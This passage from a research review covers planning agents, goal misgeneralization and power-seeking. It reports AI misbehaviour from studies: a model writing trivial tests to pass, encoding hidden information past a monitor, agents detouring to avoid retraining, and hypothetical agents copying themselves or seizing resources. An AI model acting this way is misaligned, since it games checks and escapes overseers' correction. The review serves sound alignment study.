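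Jiang and colleagues checked the pattern in 1,000 randomly generated worlds with ten states each, where Γ was 0.99. The best planning discount factor rose as the agent received more data, but on average it stayed well below 0.99 even with the largest data sets, which contained 50 short recordings each.

Recent planners show a similar pattern as the number of simulated steps increases. *ProWorld* (2026), a system for reaching goals given as images, succeeded in 66 percent of trials with a planning horizon of 3 steps, 78 percent at 5, 74 percent at 10, 68 percent at 15 and 60 percent at 20. The paper attributes the decline to accumulated prediction error.

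Long plans are also harder to find, however good the model. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain of states in which one of ten actions moves forward and the other nine lead to a permanent dead end. The planner has a perfect world model and a perfect value function, and draws 1,000 plans at random. With three-step plans, the chance that at least one avoids the dead end is 63 percent. With ten-step plans, it is about one in ten million. A planner that searched one step ahead and used the value function to choose an action would easily avoid the dead end.

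Researchers disagree about how often prediction limits reach. *Beyond the Next Step* (2026) trained a world model to predict over varying numbers of steps instead of one at a time. On targets 100 steps away in a two-room task, success rose from 36 to 68 percent, which the paper attributes to less accumulated error. The 68 percent figure comes from the best of three planners, chosen separately for each test, so it makes the method look somewhat better than it is.

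Singh's evidence points to the scoring instead. In that study, predictions 75 steps ahead had 19 percent as much error as assuming that nothing would move, and the planner looked at most 25 steps ahead. The two findings may be compatible, because retraining a world model can also change the internal coordinates in which the planner measures distance.

A model's accuracy one step ahead is a poor guide to how well it plans for distant targets. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of LeWorldModel on the two-room task. The more accurate versions planned better for nearby targets, but the most accurate one was the worst planner for distant targets. After Singh replaced the scoring, that same version became the best long-distance planner of those tested.

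When accumulated error is the problem, predicting in longer steps can help. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) compared a world model that predicts in short steps with one that predicts in longer steps. The short-step model was more accurate up to about one second ahead, and the long-step model was more accurate beyond about one and a half seconds. An agent can use the long-step model to choose a route and the short-step model to carry it out.

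### The agent has to act on what it simulates

In the planners described so far, the simulation always affects the action, but an agent built on a language model may have access to a world model and use it poorly.

In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) tested nine models that can interpret images, from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families. Four tasks required a series of actions: crossing a frozen lake without falling in, finding a location, moving objects with a robot arm, and solving Sokoban puzzles. At each turn, the agent could act in the real environment or try an action in an exact copy of it. The copy was a perfect world model, so prediction error can't explain any failure on these tasks.

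The researchers compared agents that could use the copy with agents that were unaware of it. Access lowered the average success rate of six models, left one unchanged and raised two slightly:

| Model | Success without the world model | Success with optional access | Share of cases in which the agent used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 21% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41% | 43% | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% | 18% |
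| Llama-4-Maverick | 35% | 27% | almost 100% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37% | 33% | 22% |

Llama-4-Maverick used the copy almost every time and lost the most, so willingness to simulate was not enough. GPT-5 gained on some tasks, rising from 77 to 89 percent on the frozen lake. When the researchers instructed the agents to simulate before every action, average success fell on all four tasks, and fell further than when simulating was optional.

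Some agents simulated repeatedly without making progress, and others misread the results. In four further tests, agents answered questions about images and often used a video generator to confirm a single guess instead of comparing several. Success was lower when agents simulated more, though harder cases may have prompted more simulation.

Qian and colleagues conclude that the agents' main weakness is deciding when to simulate, how to interpret the result and how to use it. Their setup also had no separate evaluator, so the language model had to score the simulated futures itself. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

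### How much search adds to a trained policy

Even when a planner works as intended, a trained policy may already take most of the same actions without searching. Hamrick and colleagues measured this by removing search from different parts of MuZero. They used eight tasks, including Atari games, small-board Go and simulated movement, and scaled the scores so that an untrained policy gets 0 and the full system gets 100.

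| Where the agent used deep search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (it looked one step ahead to compute training targets) | 46.7 |
| Computing the targets that the policy learns from | 68.5 |
| Choosing actions during training | 66.7 |
| Both of these | 90.3 |
| Both of these, and choosing actions after training | 100 |

Most of the benefit came from searching during training. By the end, the policy and value function had learned much of what search had found, and the agent could act well without it. However, search after training was crucial in Go and in swinging up a two-jointed pendulum. During training, search trees only two steps deep gave reasonable results, even in Go and Sokoban.

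*MODIP* (2026) also found that the benefit of planning depends on the task. It compared its full planner with the policy that proposes the plans. Planning helped substantially on HalfCheetah, a simulated runner, and on two kitchen tasks, but added little on two other movement tasks, where the policy was already strong.

Search can also make an agent perform worse. Chang and colleagues compared TD-MPC2, the successor to Hansen, Wang and Su's TD-MPC, with MR.Q, a similar agent that does not normally search. Removing search from TD-MPC2 made it worse on nearly all tasks, but adding the same search to MR.Q made MR.Q worse too. The two agents' world models were about equally accurate.

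The researchers trace the harm to the evaluator. It learned to score the policy's actions, but search selects other actions, whose scores are often too high. When they trained several value functions and used the lowest score, search became useful. The resulting agent improved on earlier methods across more than 50 tasks.

### Training without a reward for looking ahead

MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval") tests how much late rewards matter by removing them. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it, whereas MONA credits it only with its immediate reward, as if γ were 0. Part of that immediate reward is an overseer's advance judgement of how useful the action looks for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn the first step of a long plan, but only if the plan makes sense to the overseer.

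The aim is to prevent strategies in which an early step sets up an undeserved reward later, such as blocking the camera. Farquhar and colleagues also tested two tasks with Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one, the model wrote test cases for a programming problem, then wrote code that had to pass those tests. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests that poor code could pass. With MONA, it earned less measured reward, but its code did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

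In the other task, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right answer, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. The ordinarily trained model learned to pass the information on through tone, for instance by describing the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. The MONA model scored about as well as a model can without using nationality, and swapping the nationality did not affect its performance.

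An agent trained with MONA is safer, but it will generally get less of the reward its designers measure, and it will miss good strategies that the overseer can't appreciate in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol. Experts at first thought it was a blunder, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating that takes a single step, such as writing code that contains the expected answers.

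The overseer must judge plans without seeing their results. When the researchers based approval on the decisions of a fixed copy of the loan model, the hidden signalling came back.

Short-sighted training does not guarantee a short-sighted agent. Farquhar and colleagues point out that language models learn to predict one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and still write coherent paragraphs. Their test agents did not search at decision time. If a planner added up predicted approval over many simulated steps, an action could again score higher by setting up later rewards. The planner would then need the same short horizon as the training.

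### Comparison with Ngo's six abilities

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, approaches the question from the other direction, by asking what a highly goal-directed AI would be able to do. Ngo lists six abilities, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree:

| Ability | Meaning | Does this architecture supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | Understanding that it is part of the world and affects it | No. The world model predicts the effects of actions, but it may leave out the agent itself. |
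| Planning | Considering many possible plans, including long ones | Yes, up to the planning horizon. |
| Consequentialism | Choosing plans by the value of their outcomes | Yes, as far as the evaluator scores outcomes. |
| Scale | Sensitivity to effects that are distant in space or time | No. It depends on training and on how far the predictions and scores hold up. |
| Coherence | Internal unity behind a single plan | Partly. One evaluator ranks all the candidates, but the policy may favour different actions. |
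| Flexibility | Adapting plans as circumstances change | Yes, through replanning, where the world model and evaluator can cope with the change. |

The first four conditions in this section mostly concern scale. Ngo's list adds two abilities that they omit, coherence and self-awareness. Coherence over a long pursuit also requires the evaluator's scores to stay reasonably stable while the agent keeps learning. Self-awareness matters when success depends on the agent's own condition. A delivery robot whose world model leaves out its battery cannot plan to recharge, even if its evaluator scores a distant delivery highly.

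Scale is the hardest to judge in advance, because training always happens in a smaller setting than the real world. Ngo expects goals learned in training to extend to larger settings, and cites humans as a precedent, since some people devote their lives to events centuries away even though evolution never selected people for caring about them. In a planning agent, this would depend on how the evaluator scores states far outside its training. The experiments with new mazes and unfamiliar moves give reason to doubt that goals would extend reliably, at least in agents as small as those tested.

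## Where does the agent's goal come from, and does it last?

Before training, a learned evaluator's scores are arbitrary. Reward reshapes them through *prediction errors*. In the value-function training described earlier, the error is the gap that each update partly closes:

error = *R*ₜ₊₁ + γ*V*(*S*ₜ₊₁) − *V*(*S*ₜ)

A positive error raises the old state's score, and a negative error lowers it. If the evaluator predicted the reward exactly, the error is zero and the scores don't change, however large the reward.

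Most situations have many features, and the learning procedure has to divide the credit among them. Suppose the cup robot's evaluator adds a score for "cup on the shelf" to a score for "counter clear", and both start at 0. The robot shelves the cup, which also clears the counter, and receives a final reward of 1. The evaluator predicted 0, so the error is 1. If each score moves by a fifth of the error, both rise to 0.2. Next time the evaluator predicts 0.4, the error is 0.6, and both scores rise to 0.32. The scores level off at 0.5 each, where their total equals the reward. The robot now has two goals of equal strength, even if its owner cared about only one. Its evaluator would give a score of 0.5 to knocking the cup into the bin, because that also clears the counter.

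Suppose the robot had already learned to wipe counters, so that "counter clear" scored 1. The evaluator would then exactly predict the reward for shelving the cup, so "cup on the shelf" would stay at 0 and the robot would end up with a different goal from the same rewards.

In *My AGI Threat Model*, Byrnes assumes that reward works this way on all the concepts in the world model. This means an agent can plan only towards things it can represent. Byrnes's example is that people can like football because they have a concept of it, but they can't like a pattern they have never conceived of, even if they would find it rewarding once they encountered it. A reader commented that thinking can extend what people can like, since someone who has played one sport can form an opinion of another from a description.

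Conversely, an evaluator can score things that the program computing the reward may have no way to assess, such as the idea that the universe is infinite or a plan to alter the agent's own reward system.

### Why the scores depart from the reward

Byrnes gives five partly overlapping reasons why the evaluator will probably not match the sum of future rewards.

The first is ambiguity, because many evaluators fit the same history of rewards. If an agent loses reward whenever somebody catches it lying, its evaluator could give low scores to lying or only to getting caught. These two evaluators would give different scores to a lie that nobody will discover.

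Learning can also credit the wrong cause. Byrnes gives the example of the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who felt butterflies on a date and thought it was love, when she was actually coming down with flu.

Conflicting desires can also cause trouble, because one reward can raise the scores of several incompatible things. Byrnes, for example, wants both to eat candy and to stay healthy. When he isn't hungry, his desire for health can lead him to throw all the candy away. An agent trained to balance two motives could likewise end up with one motive shutting out the other.

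The agent's concepts can change too. An agent trained to do what its programmer wants may at first model the programmer as a single rational being. Later it learns that people have contradictory wishes that vary with context. "What the programmer wants" then no longer refers to one thing, and training never determined what should replace it.

Finally, an agent may manipulate its own training signal. People do this when they leave their phone on the far side of the room, changing the rewards they will receive later to serve a goal they have now.

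Byrnes had also written that the value function must differ from the reward function because the two take different inputs. A reader objected that nobody wants them to be equal. A correct value function, the reader pointed out, has a precise definition. It is the solution of the *Bellman equation* for a given reward function and world model:

*V*(*s*) = the highest expected value, over the available actions, of *R* + γ*V*(*s*′)

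Here *R* is the next reward and *s*′ is the next state. The exact scores in the corridor solve this equation. An evaluator is wrong to the extent that its scores differ from the solution, whether or not they resemble the reward.

Byrnes conceded that the claim should be about the *expected sum* of rewards. The practical problem remains, because solving the equation requires the reward for every state the agent could reach, and the agent knows only the rewards it has received. The solution also depends on the world model. When a wall appeared in the corridor, the old scores still solved the equation for the corridor without the wall. The reader then suggested a looser standard, that the evaluator's predictions should be reliably good and almost never catastrophically wrong. Both agreed that it is hard to see what training evidence would ensure this.

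In the same exchange, Byrnes compared reward to an outside editor that occasionally revises the agent's preferences. Between revisions, the agent plans with its current preferences. This picture is central to Byrnes's later post, *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), which criticises a proposal by David Silver and Richard Sutton. Silver and Sutton expect future agents to learn mainly from their own experience, with rewards built from measurable signals. If a user asked to get fitter, a network could compute the reward from heart rate, sleep and step count, and adjust how it combines them when the user was dissatisfied.

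Byrnes replies that a capable planner could raise such a reward in unwelcome ways, for example by strapping the step counter to a paint shaker. Adjusting the mixture doesn't help if every possible mixture has such a flaw. A perfect reward would not be enough either, because the planner chooses plans using the evaluator's scores. Training brings those scores close to the reward in familiar situations, but a powerful planner is meant to find unfamiliar plans. The reward can correct a bad score only after the agent has carried out the plan, which is too late if the plan was for the agent to copy itself to another computer or rewrite its reward function.

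Byrnes's main illustration is addictive drugs. Many people avoid trying them, even though taking them would be rewarding, because they don't want to become addicted. Some people addicted to alcohol take disulfiram, a drug that makes drinking unpleasant, to bring their rewards into line with their values. Most people would call that wise, but it would be a failure for an engineer who had designed the reward to control behaviour.

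Silver suggested in an interview that an agent whose overall goal was human well-being would notice people's distress and change course, but said this needs an enormous amount of research. Byrnes replies that someone still has to turn well-being into a signal a program can compute, and that an agent could then coerce or alter people to get that signal. He accepts that engineers can fix today's agents by watching them, changing the reward and retraining. He expects this to work until an agent can foresee the correction and plan around it, a prediction about systems that did not exist when he wrote. He says the clearest examples of the mismatch come from humans.

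### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in artificial agents. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent remains competent in new circumstances but pursues something other than what its training rewarded.

Their best-known experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. A program generated the levels, so the agent could not succeed by memorising a few of them. The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

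A later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), shows why success rates alone can hide this. Its agent, trained on 100,000 levels, collected the moved coin in 59.13 percent of levels. A baseline agent, used to estimate how often an agent picks up the coin in passing, collected it in 55.50 percent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 percent of training levels, the agent pursued the coin much more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), another replication, found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to seek them anywhere. These fixes were easy because the researchers knew which two goals they had to separate.

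Ordinary training puts little pressure on an agent to distinguish the intended goal from one that usually coincides with it. If the coin is away from its usual place in one level out of 1,000, ignoring it there lowers the average reward by at most a thousandth. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tests training methods that prioritise the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result, so that rare cases count for more. The paper proves that an idealised version of this training prevents the problem. Existing versions reduced it, but their agents sometimes still learned the wrong goal.

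The CoinRun agent chose its actions with a policy, without planning, and training used a value function to improve that policy. Langosco and colleagues examined the value function separately, so the experiment is also informative about planners. They compared its scores for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin. Scores were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference.

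The researchers then let the agent pass through the end wall. It did so all 114 times it reached the wall, even though the value function's score peaked just before it. The policy had learned to go right, while the value function had learned to favour the wall. A planner that used this value function would probably have stopped at the wall. The same training could therefore have produced either of two wrong goals, depending on which part of the agent chose the actions.

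### Newer tests

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) asked whether an agent's training history predicts what it will pursue elsewhere. They trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a small maze. Twelve agents learned one goal, and the other 96 learned two in sequence. They then gave each agent 100 attempts at each of 276 pairs of objects, some with colours or shapes it had never seen, and recorded which object it reached first.

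Each agent's preferences were surprisingly consistent. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a single score, fitted the scores to the agent's choices between some pairs of objects, and used them to predict its choices between the remaining pairs. The predictions matched the more frequent choice in 89.73 percent of cases. Training had not required this consistency, because each training maze in these runs contained only one object.

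Shape usually mattered more than colour, but the favoured feature varies from one setup to another. In one of the maze experiments by Langosco and colleagues, agents trained to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 percent of the time. Within their own setup, Brown and Young could predict much of an agent's behaviour with a simple model of how a few preferences change during training.

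Their agents did not plan either. The closest recent result for a planner comes from *What Test-Time Training Corrects in Latent World Models?* (2026), where the wrong target comes from the world model, not the evaluator. Suppose a world model always predicts that an object will end up two centimetres to the right of where it does. A planner trying to move the object to a given spot will stop when the predicted position matches that spot, which leaves the object two centimetres to the left. In general, a constant error *b* turns a goal *g* into *g* − *b*, and the agent pursues the displaced goal as skilfully as it would pursue the original.

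On an object-pushing task, this constant part made up 43 to 79 percent of the world model's error, depending on the object's shape. With an unchanged world model, the planner, which used the cross-entropy method, succeeded in 48.7 percent of trials with a familiar shape and 24.7 percent with a new one. Estimating the average error during the attempt and subtracting it raised these figures to 72.0 and 40.7 percent.

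Planners can also fail without competently pursuing any goal. *AnyGoal* (2026) gave world models new goals that combined familiar positions and actions in unfamiliar ways. A model trained on pushing a T-shaped block performed poorly on a variant that needed only ordinary navigation. Such failures are less worrying than the CoinRun result, because an agent that predicts badly is less able to carry out a harmful plan.

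Some planners propose their own intermediate targets, which adds another way for a goal to go wrong. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that a separate estimator can help by rejecting bad targets before the agent plans towards them. The estimator is also learned, so it too has to work in unfamiliar situations.

### Learning during use

If engineers freeze both the world model and the evaluator after training, the agent's goal is fixed, including any mistakes in it. Updating only the world model can change the goal, because the evaluator scores the world model's internal representations, and the same representation may stand for something different after the update.

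Reward may not correct a wrong goal in time, even if the evaluator keeps learning. The post *How hard was it to find the examples of goal misgeneralization?* argues that continual learning makes little difference, because whenever an agent acts, all its earlier experience is the training and the present moment is the test. It gives the example of an agent that learned, while trees were plentiful, to chop them down as fast as possible. The agent never stopped learning, but it learned that trees can run out only when the deforestation happened.

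Brown and Young found that agents kept some preference for features of their first goal after training on a second goal that lacked them. If the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the preference for it, and the agent learned much less about the new features. This matches the example of the robot that had already learned to wipe counters. Reversing the order of the two stages could change the agent's final preferences considerably.

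Corrections made during use can also be short-lived. In the object-pushing task, the planner did no better than the unchanged model when it started from the previous attempt's error estimate. Its success rates were 45.3 percent with the familiar shape and 16.0 percent with the new one.

### When a means becomes an end

A means can keep its score after it stops being useful, as the smaller laser did. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent explored mazes containing keys and chests. Only opening a chest earned a reward, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers tested the agent with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode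 trying to reach the pictures in the corner of the screen that showed the keys it already had.

Learned reward models can cause the same substitution. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* describes an agent trained with one on the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to climb a ladder to get a key. The reward model assigned reward to the top rung because good outcomes usually followed, so the agent stayed there indefinitely.

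The paper uses a three-state example to show how little misplaced credit this takes. An agent waits in a common state, where the reward is 0. From there it can try to reach an intermediate state, where the reward is −1 per step, and then a goal, which gives a reward of *M* and returns the agent to the common state. Suppose *M* is 20 and each attempt to leave the common state has a 1 in 100 chance of success. A full cycle then takes 102 steps on average and gives a total reward of 19, or about 0.19 per step.

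If the learned reward gives the intermediate state +1 instead of −1, completing the cycle earns a learned reward of 21 in 102 steps, or about 0.21 per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns 1 per step. The agent therefore stays there and collects a true reward of −1 at every step, the worst result possible. The error is only 2, a tenth of the goal's reward, but it has a large effect because the agent can stay in the intermediate state forever and can reach the goal only rarely.

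Byrnes worries about the same mistake on a larger scale. Suppose an AI is meant to do what its programmer wants, and the programmer badly wants to solve climate change. The AI should work on climate change only as long as the programmer wants it to. If its evaluator comes to favour solving climate change for its own sake, the AI will continue after the programmer asks it to stop.

### Protecting the current evaluator

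An agent that judges plans by its current scores may have a reason to prevent anyone from changing them. Suppose the agent in the corridor is at cell 5, heading for the right exit. If it takes the direct route, an engineer will retrain it to prefer the left exit. It can avoid the engineer by taking a detour that is two steps longer.

If the world model predicts what the agent will do after retraining, it predicts that the direct route will end at the left exit, six steps away, which is worth 0.59 by the agent's current standard. The detour leads to the right exit and is worth 5.31, so the agent takes it. The ordinary planning rule is enough to produce this choice, without any desire for self-preservation.

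But if the world model leaves out the retraining, the planner predicts that the direct route will lead to the right exit and be worth 6.56, so the agent walks straight to the engineer. The incentive therefore requires a world model that includes the agent's own learning, and an evaluator that scores the later behaviour as it would today. An evaluator that counted whatever rewards the agent would receive after retraining might give the change a high score. Which kind of evaluator a trained agent would have is part of the question of whether it pursues outcomes or the score itself.

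Byrnes thinks an agent motivated to accept correction would not have the problem, but says nobody yet knows how to produce that motivation reliably. Even if somebody did, the agent would lack it for part of its early training.

### Do distant goals lead to power-seeking?

Protecting one's goals is a *convergent instrumental goal*, meaning it would help an agent achieve any of a wide range of final goals. Staying in operation and acquiring resources are others. Many researchers treat all of these as forms of power, and fear that an agent with almost any distant objective would seek power over people.

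*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends a limited version of the claim that they will. In its model, a position is more powerful if it lets the agent choose from a larger set of *lotteries* (probability distributions over final outcomes). The agent's preferences are random and favour no outcome in advance, and it picks the lottery with the highest expected value by those preferences. If one position offers every lottery another does and some more, the agent is more likely than not to choose it. The agent is certain to choose it if the extra lotteries extend the set in every direction.

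Most real choices open some options and close others. Tarsney proves that power cannot always settle these cases, as an example with four outcomes shows. Option A lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. Option B lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2 and leaves the rest at 1/6 each. An agent that dislikes only one outcome is certain to avoid it with A but has a 5 in 6 chance of avoiding it with B. An agent that likes only one outcome has a 1 in 3 chance of getting it with A and a 1 in 2 chance with B. Without knowing more about the agent's goals, nobody can say which option it will probably take.

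Tarsney concludes that the argument predicts most when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, because an agent that can bring about almost any outcome can satisfy almost any goal. It predicts little in a world of many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and takes a lot of resources.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) accepts that power is useful for many goals but denies that agents will therefore pursue it to a catastrophic degree. For example, Thorstad would find money useful but would not rob a bank to get it, because other people's welfare also matters. An agent that disempowered humanity would have to be almost unconcerned about doing so.

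Thorstad also criticises a well-known 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. According to the theorem, of all the ways to reassign a set of rewards among states, at least as many favour states with more options as favour states with fewer. Shutdown leaves no further options, so agents should tend to avoid it. Thorstad asks what would happen if engineers replaced the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave. By the same theorem, agents should tend to enter Dreamland and spend their time on trivial activities such as counting sheep. If that seems wrong because the states in Dreamland are all much alike, then counting options is a poor way to predict behaviour.

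Thorstad's broader objection is that the goals produced by training are not random, just as someone who helps an old lady across the street was not merely lucky to avoid having a robber's values. Tarsney likewise does not claim that real AI agents will have even roughly random goals, so the disagreement is narrower than it first appears. Much of the remaining disagreement depends on how training forms the evaluator.

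Thorstad doubts that capable systems will make mistakes like the key collector's, because language models can explain what is wrong with hoarding keys. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave good reasons. This is some evidence about language models, though a reply in conversation is weaker evidence than behaviour. It applies poorly to an agent with a separate evaluator. Such an agent's world model can include what people object to, but that knowledge affects the choice of plan only if the evaluator gives it weight. In the 2025 post, Byrnes similarly thinks that language models get much of their kindness from the human text they imitate, whereas an agent trained mainly by reward would learn what upsets people as one more fact about the world.

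An agent's discount factor, γ, can determine whether it pursues a distant goal. Suppose an agent can reach its objective now for a reward of 10, or first spend ten steps gaining control of extra resources, which would double the reward. With γ = 0.9, the second plan is worth 6.97, so the agent takes the immediate reward. With γ = 0.99, the second plan is worth 18.09, so the agent gets the resources first. If taking them would harm people, this agent refrains only if its evaluator subtracts more than 8.09 from the plan's value for the harm. Thorstad expects the training of capable systems to make that penalty large enough, but Byrnes expects that it will not without some new method.

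## What happens when the search finds the evaluator's mistakes?

A planner selects the plan with the highest score, and every score contains some error. The more plans the planner compares, the more likely it is to select one because the evaluator overrated it.

Suppose 10 plans are equally good, and the evaluator's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the top-scored plan then looks about 1.5 better than it is. With 256 plans, it looks about 2.8 better. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for the largest of *n* such errors:

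expected largest error ≈ (0.2069 × ln(ln *n*) + 0.942)⁴

The bias grows slowly with the number of plans scored. A typical CEM search scores 9,000 plans for a single decision, and the formula gives 3.8 for that number. This is only a rough guide, because CEM's later plans depend on its earlier ones.

*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) studies the same bias in decision analysis, where people choose among options by their estimated value and are then disappointed. The disappointment is smaller when the options' true values differ. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives figures for three options. If all three are equally good, the chosen one falls short of its estimate by 0.85 standard deviations on average. If each is two standard deviations better than the next, the average shortfall is 0.21 standard deviations, and the chooser picks the best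 option 92 percent of the time.

An overrated plan can still be a good one. Suppose the true values of the 256 plans also vary with a standard deviation of 1. The highest score is then about 4.0 above the average, but half of that is error, so the plan is about 2.0 better than average. Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian adjustment, which moves each estimate towards its prior expectation. Here it would halve every score's distance from the average. That removes the disappointment, but the planner would still choose the same plan because the ranking stays the same. The adjustment changes the choice only when some scores are less reliable than others.

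In this example, more search leads to better plans even as the overestimate grows. Search does harm only if something else goes wrong. The evaluator's errors may be larger for the plans that the search reaches, or the search may lead the agent to abandon behaviour that already worked.

### A perfect world model with a learned evaluator

Bakshi and Bose isolated the evaluator's errors by letting the planner simulate its plans in the same simulator that served as the real environment. If a learned evaluator led to worse results than the true reward, the world model was therefore not the cause.

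The planner started from a policy trained to imitate recorded behaviour. At each step it drew 256 random variations of the policy's plan, simulated each for 20 steps, and combined them with MPPI. The evaluator was a reward model trained on labelled pairs of recorded segments. Crowd workers labelled the pairs for two simulated walking robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper. For robot-arm tasks, the labels came from a program that simulated an imperfect judge, or from the researchers, who compared clips without knowing the true returns.

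The table gives the true return. "Gentle" search used a temperature of 3 and "hard" search a temperature of 0.01.

| Task and labels | Imitating policy alone | Gentle search | Hard search | Hard search with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 2,000 crowd-labelled pairs | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopper, 2,000 crowd-labelled pairs | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Opening a drawer, 500 program-labelled pairs | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
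| Opening a drawer, 300 human-labelled pairs | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
| Sliding a plate, 500 program-labelled pairs | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

On HalfCheetah, harder search lowered the return from 480 to 262 with the learned evaluator, but raised it from 884 to 980 with the true reward. On Hopper, the evaluator is less clearly the cause, because harder search also lowered the return with the true reward, from 575 to 396. The Hopper robot tended to fall over after the 20 steps that the planner simulated.

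The human labels led to the worst result. With 300 pairs labelled by one researcher, gentle search opened the drawer in all 20 runs, but at every temperature of 0.1 or below the drawer stayed shut in all 20. Yet these labels agreed with the true ranking on 97.6 percent of the pairs for which the researcher stated a preference, and they produced the most accurate evaluator that Bakshi and Bose trained.

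The trouble seems to come from 55 pairs that the researcher could not decide. When Bakshi and Bose ordered all 300 pairs correctly, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs, and it did so again when they dropped 55 pairs at random. When they kept only the pairs that the researcher had decided, again ordered correctly, the drawer never opened. A planner has to choose among many similar plans, so it needs the close comparisons that people find hard.

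This also explains why an ordinary accuracy test does little to reveal the problem. The evaluator trained on 500 drawer pairs ranked 88 percent of unseen recorded pairs correctly, but its scores for the planner's own proposals had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true returns. The opposite happened with the Hopper evaluator, whose scores had a correlation of 0.08 with the true reward on single recorded steps but 0.66 with the true returns of the planner's proposals.

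Harder search also lowered the return when a learned world model replaced the perfect simulator, from 377 to 255 on HalfCheetah. The effect also appeared without MPPI, in a simpler test that used an evaluator to choose one of several noisy copies of the policy's action. On the drawer task, using an evaluator trained on 500 pairs to choose the best of 16 copies gave a return of 530, while taking a single noisy copy gave 755.

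Search did help on a window-opening task. Averaging the proposals equally gave a return of 295, and hard search raised it to between 375 and 392. Random variation lowers the return, because most changes to a good plan make it worse. Selection more than made up for this loss on the window task, where it was small. On the other tasks the loss was two to seven times as large, and selection recovered only part of it.

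### When search can guarantee a gain

Bakshi and Bose also worked out how hard a planner can safely search when it knows only the typical size of the evaluator's errors. Three quantities matter at each decision:

- The *gain* is how much better the weighted plans are than the plain average of all the proposals. The planner sees an estimated gain, based on scores, but wants the true gain.
- The *error spread*, σ, is the standard deviation of the evaluator's errors across the proposals. An error that all proposals share has no effect on the choice.
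- The *distance moved*, *s*, measures how unequally the planner weights the proposals. It is 0 if all count equally. If the planner divides its weight evenly among the best *k* of *N* plans, *s* is √(*N*/*k* − 1), which is about 16 for the single best of 256.

The true gain can then fall short of the estimated gain by at most σ × *s*.

Suppose the scores of 256 plans are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and σ is 0.5. Choosing the single best plan gives an estimated gain of 2.8, but errors could reduce this by as much as 8.0, leaving the agent 5.2 worse off. Spreading the weight over the best 64 plans lowers the estimated gain to 1.3, but errors can reduce this by at most 0.9, so the agent gains at least 0.4.

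The estimated gain cannot exceed the standard deviation of the scores multiplied by *s*. The theorem follows from comparing this limit with the possible loss. If the error spread is smaller than the spread of the scores, some gentle search guarantees a gain. Otherwise, no weighting can guarantee one, and the safest choice is not to search. Once the scores and returns are on the same scale, the condition for a guaranteed gain is that the scores correlate positively with the true returns across the proposals. The drawer evaluator's correlation is 0.07, so it barely meets this condition.

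The theorem also gives the safest weights, which are zero below a cutoff score and rise linearly above it, whereas MPPI's weights rise exponentially. By this standard, hard search, which chooses a single plan, becomes riskier as the number of samples *N* increases, because the possible loss grows with √*N*, much faster than the highest score does.

This guarantee covers the worst possible errors, and ordinary errors do less harm. Bakshi and Bose checked 2,042 states, using the true error spread in the safe rule. The rule never lost, and its average gain was between 0.05 and 0.53 standard deviations. Hard MPPI search had a higher average gain in ten of thirteen settings, but it lost between 1.6 and 8.0 standard deviations in its worst state. An agent that replans at every step has many chances to meet such a state.

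The guarantee covers only the choice among the simulated plans. On the plate task, hard search made choices that scored well over the 20 simulated steps, even on the true reward, and the loss came after those steps.

### An imperfect world model with a fixed measure of distance

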